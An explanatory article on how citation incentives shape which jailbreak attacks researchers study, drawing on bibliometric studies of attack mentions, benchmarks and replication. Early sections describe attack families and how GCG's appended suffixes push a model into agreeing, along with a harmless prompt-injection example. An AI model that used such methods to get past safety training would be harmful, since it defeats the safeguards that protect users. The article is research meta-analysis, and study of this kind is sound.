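# How research attention shapes which jailbreak attacks are studied and defended against

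## What is a jailbreak attack, and how is attention to one measured?

A jailbreak attack is an input, or a method for producing inputs, that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to continue text from a vast body of human writing, which includes instructions for crimes, abuse and other material that developers do not want a chatbot to produce. Developers therefore add safety training, a later stage that rewards acceptable answers and discourages harmful ones.

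Researchers have published many jailbreak attacks, and defences against them, since 2023. As in other academic work, researchers compete for citations, conference places and sometimes headlines. It is an open question whether that competition steers them towards naming new attacks and away from checking old ones or building defences.

### A harmless example

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, built a test in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple". They collected 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what colour comes from mixing red and blue, and kept 285 of them for the final test. Vicuna, an open model with no defence against the word, avoided it in only 10.9% of its answers. They then gave three models safety training, using pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to adjust each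 model to prefer the answer without it. Afterwards all three avoided "purple" on every test question, with one answering the question about red and blue by describing a colour "intermediate between the two".

An automated search found strings of characters that, when added to the end of a question, made the models use the word again in at least 96.5% of answers. Kim and colleagues then trained the models on ten such strings, after which the models resisted every new string of the same kind. But when the researchers reran the search against the retrained models, the models avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time (one of the three gave way only after a change in the input format). The drop from 100% to at most 8.7% illustrates why security researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they test.

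Defences can also sit outside the model, as guardrails that screen or rewrite its input or inspect its output. When a second model paraphrased each question, nearly all the strings stopped working, until the researchers designed an attack that accounted for the paraphrasing. A filter that withheld any answer containing "purple" did work, because anyone can write an exact test for one word. That success does not carry over to real harms because "harmful" content has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues stress in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). Developers therefore layer imperfect defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. According to the report, attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did, but still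 at a relatively high rate.

A jailbreak comes from the person using the model, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from someone else, who hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a web page might contain an invisible line telling any chatbot that summarises it to write "purple". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection. It also recognises a direct form, in which the user types instructions that compete with those of the application's designer.

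### Families of attack and the success rate

Most jailbreaks belong to a few broad families. Automated search uses a program to generate and test variants of an input, keeping those that bring the model closer to complying. Role-play and persuasion wrap the request in a character, a story or an argument that makes refusal seem out of place. Encoding and translation put the request into a cipher, a code or a less common language, which the model can read but its safety training hardly covered. Many-turn conversations begin harmlessly and approach the request over several messages. Real attacks mix these families. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 studies in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a security survey that organises and assesses earlier work). They gave each method every label that applied, so counts by family can add up to more than the number of methods.

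To score an attack, researchers run it on a benchmark, which is a shared set of requests with rules for scoring, and a judge decides which responses count as successes. The judge may be a person, a word list or another language model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then a simple fraction:

ASR = successful responses ÷ requests tested

On the purple test, Vicuna after safety training avoided the word in about 10 of its 285 answers under attack. The attack succeeded on the other 275, so its ASR was 275 ÷ 285, or 96.5%. The judge was a search for that one word. Early work on real harms also relied on word matching, and Rando and colleagues describe how the field moved to using language models as judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that automated judges define success differently, so one may accept a response that another rejects. Hong and colleagues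 treat an ASR as describing the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge together.

The figure also needs a baseline, because models sometimes answer harmful requests without any attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a recent test covering many systems and types of hazard, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. The attacks therefore account for 7.57 percentage points of the 18.65%.

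### GCG and AdvBench

Two names that recur throughout the literature come from one preprint, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). One is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the automated search that Kim and colleagues later used in their test with the word "purple". GCG needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters. It looks for a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has started to agree will carry on. Strings found on small open models often worked on commercial ones too, where the researchers had only black-box access, so they could send messages and read the replies but not inspect the parameters. The preprint reports ASRs of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a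 request as a success if any of several strings worked.

Those figures are from 2023. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found generally lower success rates on the newer models.

The GCG paper also introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. An attack succeeded if the model reproduced the string exactly or made "a reasonable attempt" at the behaviour. Deciding what counted as a reasonable attempt sometimes took human judgement. AdvBench has stayed in use longer than the models it first tested. Three years after the GCG paper, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 30 attacks on ten models.

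GCG closely resembles an earlier method called AutoPrompt and differs mainly in one step of the search. Zou and colleagues wrote that GCG's key elements had all existed in very similar forms before. Yet on the exact-match strings, GCG succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. A small variation on a known attack can be a real advance, so nobody can dismiss the many later variants as relabelling without testing them.

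### How a jailbreak paper travels

Authors usually first post a preprint, a public version that other researchers have not yet reviewed. They then submit the paper to a conference, where anonymous reviewers assess it on criteria such as soundness and novelty. This takes months, and authors often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference. Meanwhile, other researchers read and cite the preprint, which may still change. Fang and colleagues, for instance, posted their preprint in February 2026 and revised it in July.

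Preprints can follow a new model within weeks. Meta released its open model Llama 2 in July 2023, and the GCG preprint, posted the same month, reported attacks on it. An author who already has a working attack and a set of requests needs only to run them on the new model. Authors also have a reason to post early, because the model may change while they wait for a conference decision. Developers often patch a model once someone reports an attack, according to Rando and colleagues, and they update commercial models without announcing it. Zou and colleagues warned on their project's website that some of their exact strings would probably stop working, since they had told the affected companies before publication.

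Such changes also make results harder to check. Reproduction means obtaining a paper's reported result again under the paper's own settings, while replication means testing whether the claim holds with new data, models or judges. Fang and colleagues attempted reproduction by rebuilding 30 attacks and running each one, as far as they could, with its original model, requests and judge. They came closer to replication when they tested all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge. An attack may reproduce but fail to replicate if the reported number was correct only for one model in one month.

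### Measures of attention

Nobody keeps a record of how much attention each attack receives, so researchers rely on stand-ins.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paper count | Papers on a topic in a database or curated list | Differences in importance; papers that use other terms |
| Mentions | Times that papers name a given attack | Whether the authors ran the attack or only listed it |
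| Citations | Later papers that list the work as a reference | Why they cite it; recent work has had less time to gather any |
| Citation density | Citations per day since public release | Whether anyone used the work; whether interest lasted |
| GitHub stars | Bookmarks that users give to code on the site GitHub | Papers without public code; whether the user ran the code |
| Press coverage | News stories and press releases | Technical merit; work that no press office promotes |

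Even the paper count depends on choices about which papers to include. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, needed a rule to exclude papers about unlocking iPhones, which is also called jailbreaking. Their search for work on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, returned about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned the term only as background.

Mentions take more work to count. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 papers, then merged aliases and duplicates into 2,521 groups. The merging required judgement. For example, they kept "GCG" separate from "adversarial suffix", the string that GCG produces. In a spot check, the extraction caught 76 of 85 attacks. The nine it missed were mostly lesser known, so the count probably overrepresents well-known attacks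 slightly.

Citation density corrects for a paper's age by dividing its citations by the days since publication. A paper with 900 citations after 300 days has a density of 3 per day, while one with 1,500 citations after 1,000 days has a density of 1.5. Chu and colleagues, who exclude self-citations, use density as a sign of how widely researchers adopt a benchmark, though they acknowledge that it measures actual use imperfectly. Stars seem to reflect a partly different audience. Among the safety benchmarks in their study, the rank correlation between stars per day and citations per day was 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Only 44% of the 382 other safety papers they examined had accessible code, so most of that group had no stars to count.

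Publicity is even harder to quantify, because a count of headlines leaves out the qualifications in the press release and the paper. Carnegie Mellon University titled its press release for GCG *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The headline stresses discovery, although the paper had acknowledged how much the method owed to earlier work. In the release, co-author Matt Fredrikson cautioned that the direct harm from such chatbot outputs "may not be especially severe" for now.

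### Two forces

Two incentives could shape which attacks researchers study, and they may favor different attacks. One is citation momentum, where work that people have already noticed tends to gain more notice. This pattern is also known as cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. Anyone who proposes a new attack needs an older one to compare it with, and GCG is a natural choice. Each comparison with GCG adds a citation and makes it a more natural choice for the next paper.

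The other incentive is novelty, since an attack with its own name is easier to present as a contribution than a re-test of someone else's. Iyer and colleagues observe that researchers often rediscover attacks with slight variations, and they found GCG alone under 29 different names. Variant spellings and abbreviations can count as names, so this number is better evidence of inconsistent naming than of researchers competing to coin new terms.

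Momentum on its own would keep researchers returning to a few old attacks, and the demand for novelty would spread them over many new ones. The two can also reinforce each other, as when a paper names a new attack and cites GCG as the one to beat. In a literature made of such papers, everyone would cite a handful of attacks, hardly anyone but the inventors would study the many others, and researchers would get little credit for going back to check either group.

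Finding that pattern would not show why it arose. GCG came with public code, a set of requests and large gains over earlier methods, which were all good reasons to use it regardless of who wrote it. Chu and colleagues likewise found that benchmark papers by prominent authors gather more citations, but their data cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of the quality of the work.

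## How concentrated is research attention on a few attacks?

Research on language model safety has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar, which lists preprints as well as reviewed papers, and found more than 250,000 papers on language models published within two years of the release, nearly 50,000 of them on safety. The safety total may include papers that only mention safety in passing, since most results of their search for hallucination mentioned that topic only in passing.

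Conference papers are fewer but easier to define. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Their definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems but leaves out most work on social bias and on the reliability of narrower models, so a broader definition would give higher shares.

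The share is more informative than the number of papers, because AI research as a whole also grew. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 2,445 papers at five major conferences in 2017 and about 19,800 in 2025. In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while their share grew about 13-fold.

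Attacks account for a sizeable minority of safety research. Silva and Oduro classified 422 of 2,182 safety papers (19.3%) as red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it, and 761 as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Jailbreaks seem to attract more papers than some neighbouring problems. Of the 382 papers Chu and colleagues drew from four curated reading lists, 246 were about jailbreaks and 33 about prompt injection, though these counts also depend on what the curators chose to include.

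### Counting attacks

The most direct evidence of how concentrated research attention is comes from Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They took 932 papers, dated from early 2023 to 10 April 2026, from a database of attacks and vulnerabilities kept by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI systems. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every named attack that each paper discussed and mark whether the paper had introduced it. Only attacks on a running model counted, so the list excludes tampering with training data. Sixty-nine papers contained no such attack. The other 863 yielded 6,366 mentions, which the team merged into 2,521 attack groups.

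To merge the mentions, they standardised the spelling, removed duplicates and compiled more than 50 clusters of aliases by hand. They used explicit rules to separate broad labels from specific attacks, so that GCG was not merged into "gradient-based". They then looked for contradictions, such as two papers each claiming to have introduced the same attack, and reviewed 76 suspect cases. They overturned 33 claims of novelty, five of which were rediscoveries that did not credit the original. In 16 other cases, they found that different methods had been grouped under one name.

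Their remaining checks mostly concern a later step, sorting the groups into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. Gemini did about 95% of the sorting. Human reviewers accepted 184 of 200 sampled assignments. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same 200 attacks, it chose the same type as Gemini 63% of the time and the same broad target of attack 94.5% of the time. Totals for broad targets are therefore more dependable than counts for any one type.

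The choice of papers is a bigger worry, because Promptfoo does not publish its criteria for including them. To test the database's coverage, Iyer and colleagues checked the references of an independent survey. The database contained only eight of the 26 attack papers that fell within its scope. Every technique from the other 18 still appeared in the taxonomy, because papers in the database discussed it. The collection therefore probably captures most kinds of attack, but it might not accurately reflect how often researchers discuss each one.

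The team argue that a bias towards well-studied areas would strengthen their case, since neglected areas would be even more neglected than they report. That reasoning works for their aim of finding gaps in benchmarks. But the same bias is a problem for measuring concentration, because it would make research look more concentrated than it is. Gemini's tendency to miss lesser-known attacks would have the same effect.

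### Two attacks under forty names

GCG appears in 376 papers, or 44% of those that discuss any attack. AutoDAN, an automated method that writes fluent jailbreak prompts instead of GCG's odd strings of characters, appears in 259, or 30%. If each paper counts once per attack, these two of the 2,521 groups account for about 10% of all mentions. The remaining groups average 2.3 mentions each. For a newly invented attack, one of those mentions comes from the paper that introduced it.

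Mentions are most concentrated on search methods, the programs that generate attacks. Iyer and colleagues sorted these separately from jailbreak techniques, such as role-play or encoding. The 492 groups of search methods have 2,465 mentions, or about five per group, compared with about two per group for jailbreak techniques.

The names vary far more than the attacks do. The 376 papers on GCG use 29 different names for it, and the 259 papers on AutoDAN use 11. Searching for a single name therefore undercounts a popular attack, and treating each name as a separate attack overcounts the number of distinct attacks. Both errors make research look more varied than it is. Merging the names removes much of this problem but requires deciding how different two methods must be to count separately. The taxonomy's heading for GCG, for instance, contains 67 attack groups. Counting them as one attack would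 make the literature look much more concentrated, while counting every small change as a new attack would make it look much less concentrated.

Records can also credit an attack to the wrong source. Iyer and colleagues checked 100 attributions, confirmed 72 and found 14 wrong. The rest were for attacks too generic to have a clear originator. The wrong attributions often credited the first academic paper about an attack that had begun informally among users.

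### What attackers aim for, and how much is new

Nearly 84% of the mentions concern attacks meant to get past a model's safety training and produce harmful text. The main alternative is to make a model take a harmful action, for example by misusing a tool it controls. The balance has shifted as developers have given models more tools. Between the second half of 2023 and early 2026, the share of attack groups aimed at harmful text fell from 92% to 74%, while the share aimed at hijacking systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. All categories, including harmful text, grew in absolute terms.

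Iyer and colleagues also tracked how many mentions were of attacks introduced in the same paper. The table leaves out the first half of 2023, for which they had only three papers. Its last column shows the number of new attacks per paper.

| Period | Papers | Attack mentions | New attacks | New share of mentions | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
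| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| January–10 April 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The team say the new share is settling at around 18%, which they take as a sign that the field is maturing as it grows. Around 18% is the correct average, but the share has risen in every period since late 2024. The team caution that Gemini may miss obscure new attacks, which would make the field look more mature than it is.

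The 18% share of new attacks is compatible with nearly every paper introducing an attack of its own, because the denominator includes every older attack that a paper discusses as background or for comparison. For example, a paper that introduces one attack and discusses four others has a new share of 20%. The average paper in the database introduces more than one attack, although some introduce several and others none. This average is weak evidence about safety research in general, because a database devoted to attacks will contain many papers that propose them.

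After the checks, 1,133 of the 2,521 groups still counted as new. This is an upper limit, because a false claim in one paper goes unnoticed if no other paper contradicts it.

### What GCG's popularity means

Most of the 376 papers that name GCG probably do so for reasons other than proposing a new version of it, such as comparing an unrelated attack with it, testing a defence against it or describing earlier work. Of the 67 groups under the GCG heading, 27 count as new attacks. Even if each of these came from a different paper, they would account for only 7% of the 376. The true share of GCG derivatives is probably higher, because the taxonomy has 26 types of gradient-based search and some relatives of GCG must fall under the other types.

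Using GCG as a common baseline lets researchers compare the strength of different attacks, which they could not do if every team chose a different predecessor. It also gives several teams a reason to run the same old method, which is in some ways the opposite of chasing novelty. This is probably the closest that a field devoted to new attacks will come to routine replication. It is unclear how much replication takes place, because a paper can mention GCG without running it.

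The data fit a literature in which many papers present a new attack and report that it beats GCG, a few attacks come up repeatedly, and hardly anyone discusses the rest again. The data would look much the same whether researchers wanted recognition or had found real weaknesses that older attacks missed.

### Measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient

Saying that 44% of papers mention GCG describes one attack. To describe a whole distribution, researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. It is 0 when every item receives the same amount and approaches 1 when a single item receives everything. To calculate it, sort the counts from smallest to largest and multiply each by its position in the order. With *n* items, the formula is:

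Gini = 2 × (sum of position × count) ÷ (*n* × total count) − (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*

Suppose four attacks receive 0, 0, 10 and 90 mentions. Multiplying each count by its position, from 1 to 4, and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 30 + 360 = 390. Twice that is 780, and dividing by 4 × 100 gives 1.95. Subtracting 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, leaves a Gini of 0.70.

The Gini coefficient depends heavily on whether attacks with no mentions are included. Without the two unmentioned attacks, the counts 10 and 90 give a Gini of 0.40. A list of attacks compiled from mentions omits every attack with no mentions, so any Gini calculated from it will understate the inequality among all existing attacks.

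Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, applied the measure to 7.18 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. To measure attention, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year. The Gini of these counts stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Gini for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. Both calculations omit zeros, so each year's citation figure excludes papers that nobody cited that year.

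These results cover all of computer science, so they do not show that AI research itself became narrower. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same period, so some of the rise could come from people moving into AI from other areas. Keywords are also an imperfect guide to ideas. If thousands of papers all use the term "language model", the Gini rises even if they study different problems.

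*Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) is a smaller citation study that focuses more closely on jailbreaks. It collected 410 papers from two indexes of academic literature, using search terms that included "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". The papers averaged 4.09 citations, or about 1,680 in total. The most cited paper, by Wei and colleagues on how safety training fails, had 313, and the next three had 187, 113 and 87. Those four papers make up 1% of the collection but received about 42% of its citations, so the Gini coefficient must be at least about 0.41.

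Age explains part of that gap. The average paper was about four months old and had had little time to be cited, whereas the top four date from 2023 and 2024. The study also excludes work that exists only as a preprint, which is probably why the GCG paper is not among the most cited.

### Does a large field settle on a fixed canon?

The few attacks that get most of the attention could change from year to year. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that in science generally, this turnover slows as a field grows. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many.

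They measured turnover by comparing each year's list of the 50 most cited papers in a subject with the next year's, using a rank correlation where 1 would mean no change in order. The expected correlation was 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. The leading papers also took a larger share of citations as subjects grew. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, and the bottom half's share had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%.

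Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. First, readers and reviewers who cannot keep up with new work understand it by relating it to papers they already know, so authors learn to frame their work around those papers and keep citing them. Second, new ideas arrive so fast that they crowd one another out before any can gain a following. The few papers that succeed in large fields tend to do so quickly. In a field of 1,000 papers a year, a paper that reached the top 0.1% by citations typically took nine years to get there, compared with less than one year in a field of 100,000. If readers no longer discover good work gradually through other papers' references, the attention a paper gets when it is released may matter more.

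It is unclear whether a field's growth concentrates attention or concentrated attention helps the field grow. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that a young field explores several directions until it finds a fruitful one, and that the resulting canon then helps the field grow. They found that field size had an effect beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other explanations.

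It is also unclear how large a field jailbreak research belongs to. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, which would place safety near the small end of the range, where rankings change a great deal from year to year. It would be much higher in the range if measured by the nearly 50,000 papers that Chu and colleagues counted over two years. To test directly how much attack rankings change, researchers could rank the 50 most mentioned attacks in each half-year and check how many keep their places in the next. Iyer and colleagues have published the dated records needed to do this.

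## What predicts which papers get cited?

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this form of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have much receive more. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, applied the idea to papers. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), he proposed a statistical model of situations in which success breeds success.

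A simple form of the model sets each paper's chance of receiving the next citation:

Chance for paper *i* = (*k*ᵢ + *a*) ÷ sum of (*k*ⱼ + *a*) over all papers *j*

*k* is the number of citations a paper has so far, and *a* is a small constant. Without *a*, a paper with no citations could never receive its first. The table shows the formula's results for three papers, first with *a* = 1 and then with a much larger value.

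| Citations so far | Chance of the next citation, *a* = 1 | Chance of the next citation, *a* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 ÷ 113 = 89.4% | 150 ÷ 260 = 57.7% |
| 10 | 11 ÷ 113 = 9.7% | 60 ÷ 260 = 23.1% |
| 0 | 1 ÷ 113 = 0.9% | 50 ÷ 260 = 19.2% |

In Price's model, an early lead in citations matters more when the constant is smaller. A paper that goes uncited for a while isn't penalized directly, but its chances of being cited still shrink as other papers gain citations.

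The formula has no term for quality, and equally good papers can end up with very different citation counts. Suppose three equally good papers appear on the same day with no citations. With *a* = 1, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the first citation. The paper that gets it then has a 50% chance of getting the next one, and the other two have 25% each. In the long run, the most cited of the three gets about 61% of all the citations on average, and the least cited gets about 11%.

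Differences in quality between papers could produce the same citation shares as luck. To distinguish the two, researchers need information about the papers and the people who wrote them.

### Citations of safety benchmarks

Chu and colleagues collected such information for 31 benchmark papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination released between November 2022 and November 2024. They used the 382 other safety papers as a comparison group, but their analysis of what predicts citations is based on the 31 benchmark papers.

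Author prominence had one of the strongest links to citations. Each benchmark's prominence was measured by the highest h-index among its authors. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The rank correlation between this measure and citation density was 0.71. The data were shuffled 10,000 times to see how often a correlation that strong appeared by chance. The significance threshold was also stricter than usual, because testing many pairs of variables will produce a few correlations by luck.

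The correlation is probably not a fluke, but its size is uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.71 across 31 papers is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85. Chu and colleagues point out that their 31 papers cover every benchmark that met their criteria, rather than a sample. The uncertainty therefore matters much less for conclusions about those benchmarks than for conclusions about jailbreak papers in general.

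They also tested whether papers with working code are cited more. They grouped the benchmarks by whether the code ran, tested for any difference in citation density among the groups, and then compared the groups in pairs. Papers with working code had a significantly higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (*p* = 0.004; a gap this large would be rare if the groups did not really differ). Working code and broken code did not differ significantly, but only about three benchmarks had scripts that would not run, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

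Automated tools scored each repository's code on coding standards, complexity, ease of maintenance and errors, and none of these scores correlated significantly with citations. But with at most 27 public repositories to compare, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.4 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so a modest link between good code and citations could easily have gone unnoticed. When Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 safety researchers, 20 said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper and 14 said it made no difference. Four respondents volunteered another influence: whether a major lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic had written a blog post about the work.

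If researchers mainly cited new methods, benchmarks should receive fewer citations than the other safety papers. They did on average (30.6 compared with 47.8), but a few very popular papers can raise an average. A comparison of ranks found no significant difference in citation density, though a randomly chosen benchmark was slightly more likely than not to outrank a randomly chosen paper from the other group. Among jailbreak papers, benchmarks also had the higher average citation density.

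This is some evidence that work on measurement can earn as much recognition as other safety research. We can't infer much from it about replication, because a benchmark is also a new, named product, and everyone who uses it has to cite it. The 382 other papers include work on attacks, defences and hallucination, so the comparison can't show how attack papers alone did.

### Reputation or merit?

The correlation between prominence and citations could have several explanations. Readers may pay more attention to names they recognise. Well-known researchers may also do better work, choose more useful topics, or have more students and money to help them maintain and promote a benchmark. Chu and colleagues had no independent measure of scientific quality, so they could not compare equally good benchmarks by famous and unknown authors. It seems unlikely that popular benchmarks made their authors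 prominent, because a single paper can raise an h-index by only one point.

The usual way to separate such factors is a regression, which estimates the effect of one while holding the others constant. Chu and colleagues ran one with eight factors, but 31 papers were too few to separate them reliably. For example, a higher h-index predicted more citations, while a higher total citation count for the most cited author predicted fewer, although both measure prominence. They treat the regression as exploratory and draw no conclusions from it.

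An experiment could do better by changing only the name on a paper. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) describes a study that did roughly this. The psychologists Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names on 12 articles that journals had already accepted, then resubmitted the articles. Reviewers rejected most of them, citing serious methodological errors.

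Reviewers might well have rejected many of the articles under any name, so the rejections don't show that the original names had got the articles accepted. Dougherty and Horne also describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two independent panels assessed the same random sample of submissions. The organisers put the arbitrariness of the decisions at 60%, on a scale where decisions with no arbitrariness would score 0% and purely random ones 78%.

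Both experiments are about acceptance, so they are relevant to citations only if acceptance leads to citations. Acceptance may not matter much for citations in a field where researchers read preprints. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citation density between benchmarks from leading conferences, other conferences and preprints (*p* = 0.072), though again the groups were small.

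Dougherty and Horne list other factors that are associated with higher citation counts but have little to do with merit, including the length of the title, whether it contains a colon or hyphen, the size of the author's social network, and whether the author posted a preprint or used social media. Papers on fashionable topics also get cited more. This last pattern is the most relevant to jailbreaks because it gives even little-known researchers a reason to join a crowded area.

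### Do reliable findings get more citations?

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) provides evidence that citations do not closely track merit. The study covered 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate: 41 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

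The gap persisted after the failed replications came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a large sample of later papers that cited findings that had failed to replicate, and only 12% acknowledged the failure, so the extra citations did not come mainly from critics.

The result drew wide coverage, some of it wrong. In a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that the press release misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that it is a mistake to label a paper replicable or nonreplicable based on whether one replication crossed a threshold.

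Newer data support that objection. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate claims from 164 papers and judged the results by 13 criteria. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion, partly because some criteria suited only some of the papers. By the significance test that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used, the rate was 49.3%.

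Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a measure without a cutoff, the size of the effect in the replication relative to the original. Papers whose effects held up fully had about 85 fewer citations than papers whose effects vanished, but this result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). The gap was small and not significant in the psychology project alone, and was largest for *Nature* and *Science*.

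Their explanation is that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Experts who bet on the replications beforehand were good at picking which would succeed, and the papers they doubted had more citations, which supports this explanation. In the research programme that included Tyner and colleagues' replications, the best human forecasts were right 76% to 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). But nobody in the 2021 study could see which papers the journals had rejected, so the explanation remains a guess. A commenter on Gelman's blog offered a simpler explanation, that surprising results are more likely than dull ones to be errors or flukes and also attract more interest. In that case, the pattern would appear even if reviewers applied the same standard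 to every paper.

Dougherty and Horne examined a larger set of 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and found that citation counts did not predict success. The data were about 13 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. Their set overlaps with the psychology papers in the 2021 study but contains few papers from the most prestigious journals, where Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found the biggest gap. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that unreliable work generally gets more citations, and no reason to treat a high citation count as a sign that a result will replicate.

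### What happens after someone checks?

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had all failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations before and after the failure. This avoided a comparison with papers that did replicate, which may differ in many other ways. After modelling how citations normally rise and fall as a paper ages, they estimated that the papers received 14% fewer citations than they would have without the failed replication, about 21 a year instead of 24. The shortfall grew with time.

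This is compatible with the 2021 result, since a paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than comparable papers. Clark and colleagues caution that other factors, such as general criticism of older methods, may have caused part of the decline. Even if the failed replications caused all of it, the correction is small, since the papers kept receiving most of their citations.

Economics looks worse. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer studied replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Hardly anyone cited the comments, and they did not affect citations of the original papers, even when they identified substantive problems.

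This may be the most useful result from another science for the argument about jailbreaks, because it concerns how researchers are rewarded for checking others' work. The comments appeared in one of the most prestigious journals in economics and still attracted little notice. A researcher choosing between a new project and a replication would therefore have good reason to pick the new project. However, the result covers only one journal, and readers may overlook short comments for reasons unrelated to their content.

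Systems biology, a field that works mostly with code, provides a counterexample. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compares computer models of biological systems that other people could reproduce with models that they could not. For papers from 2013 to 2020, the reproducible models had on average 3.4 more citations, or about 30% more.

Jailbreak research is closer to this case than to psychology, since researchers can often download an attack's code and rerun it. The result also fits Chu and colleagues' finding about working code. Both studies show a reward for researchers who make their own work easy to reuse, but neither shows one for researchers who check someone else's work.

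### Is there a penalty for new ideas?

The evidence so far suggests that citations favour interesting new results over careful checks, but the most original work can take a long time to gain recognition. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. For example, a paper that cited a linguistics journal and a cryptography journal would score highly if no earlier paper had cited both.

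Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, across all disciplines, and tracked their citations. Novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in any period shorter than five years. They became significantly more likely to be among the most cited only after at least nine years, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. Standard citation indicators typically cover two or three years, so they would miss much of the eventual success of novel work.

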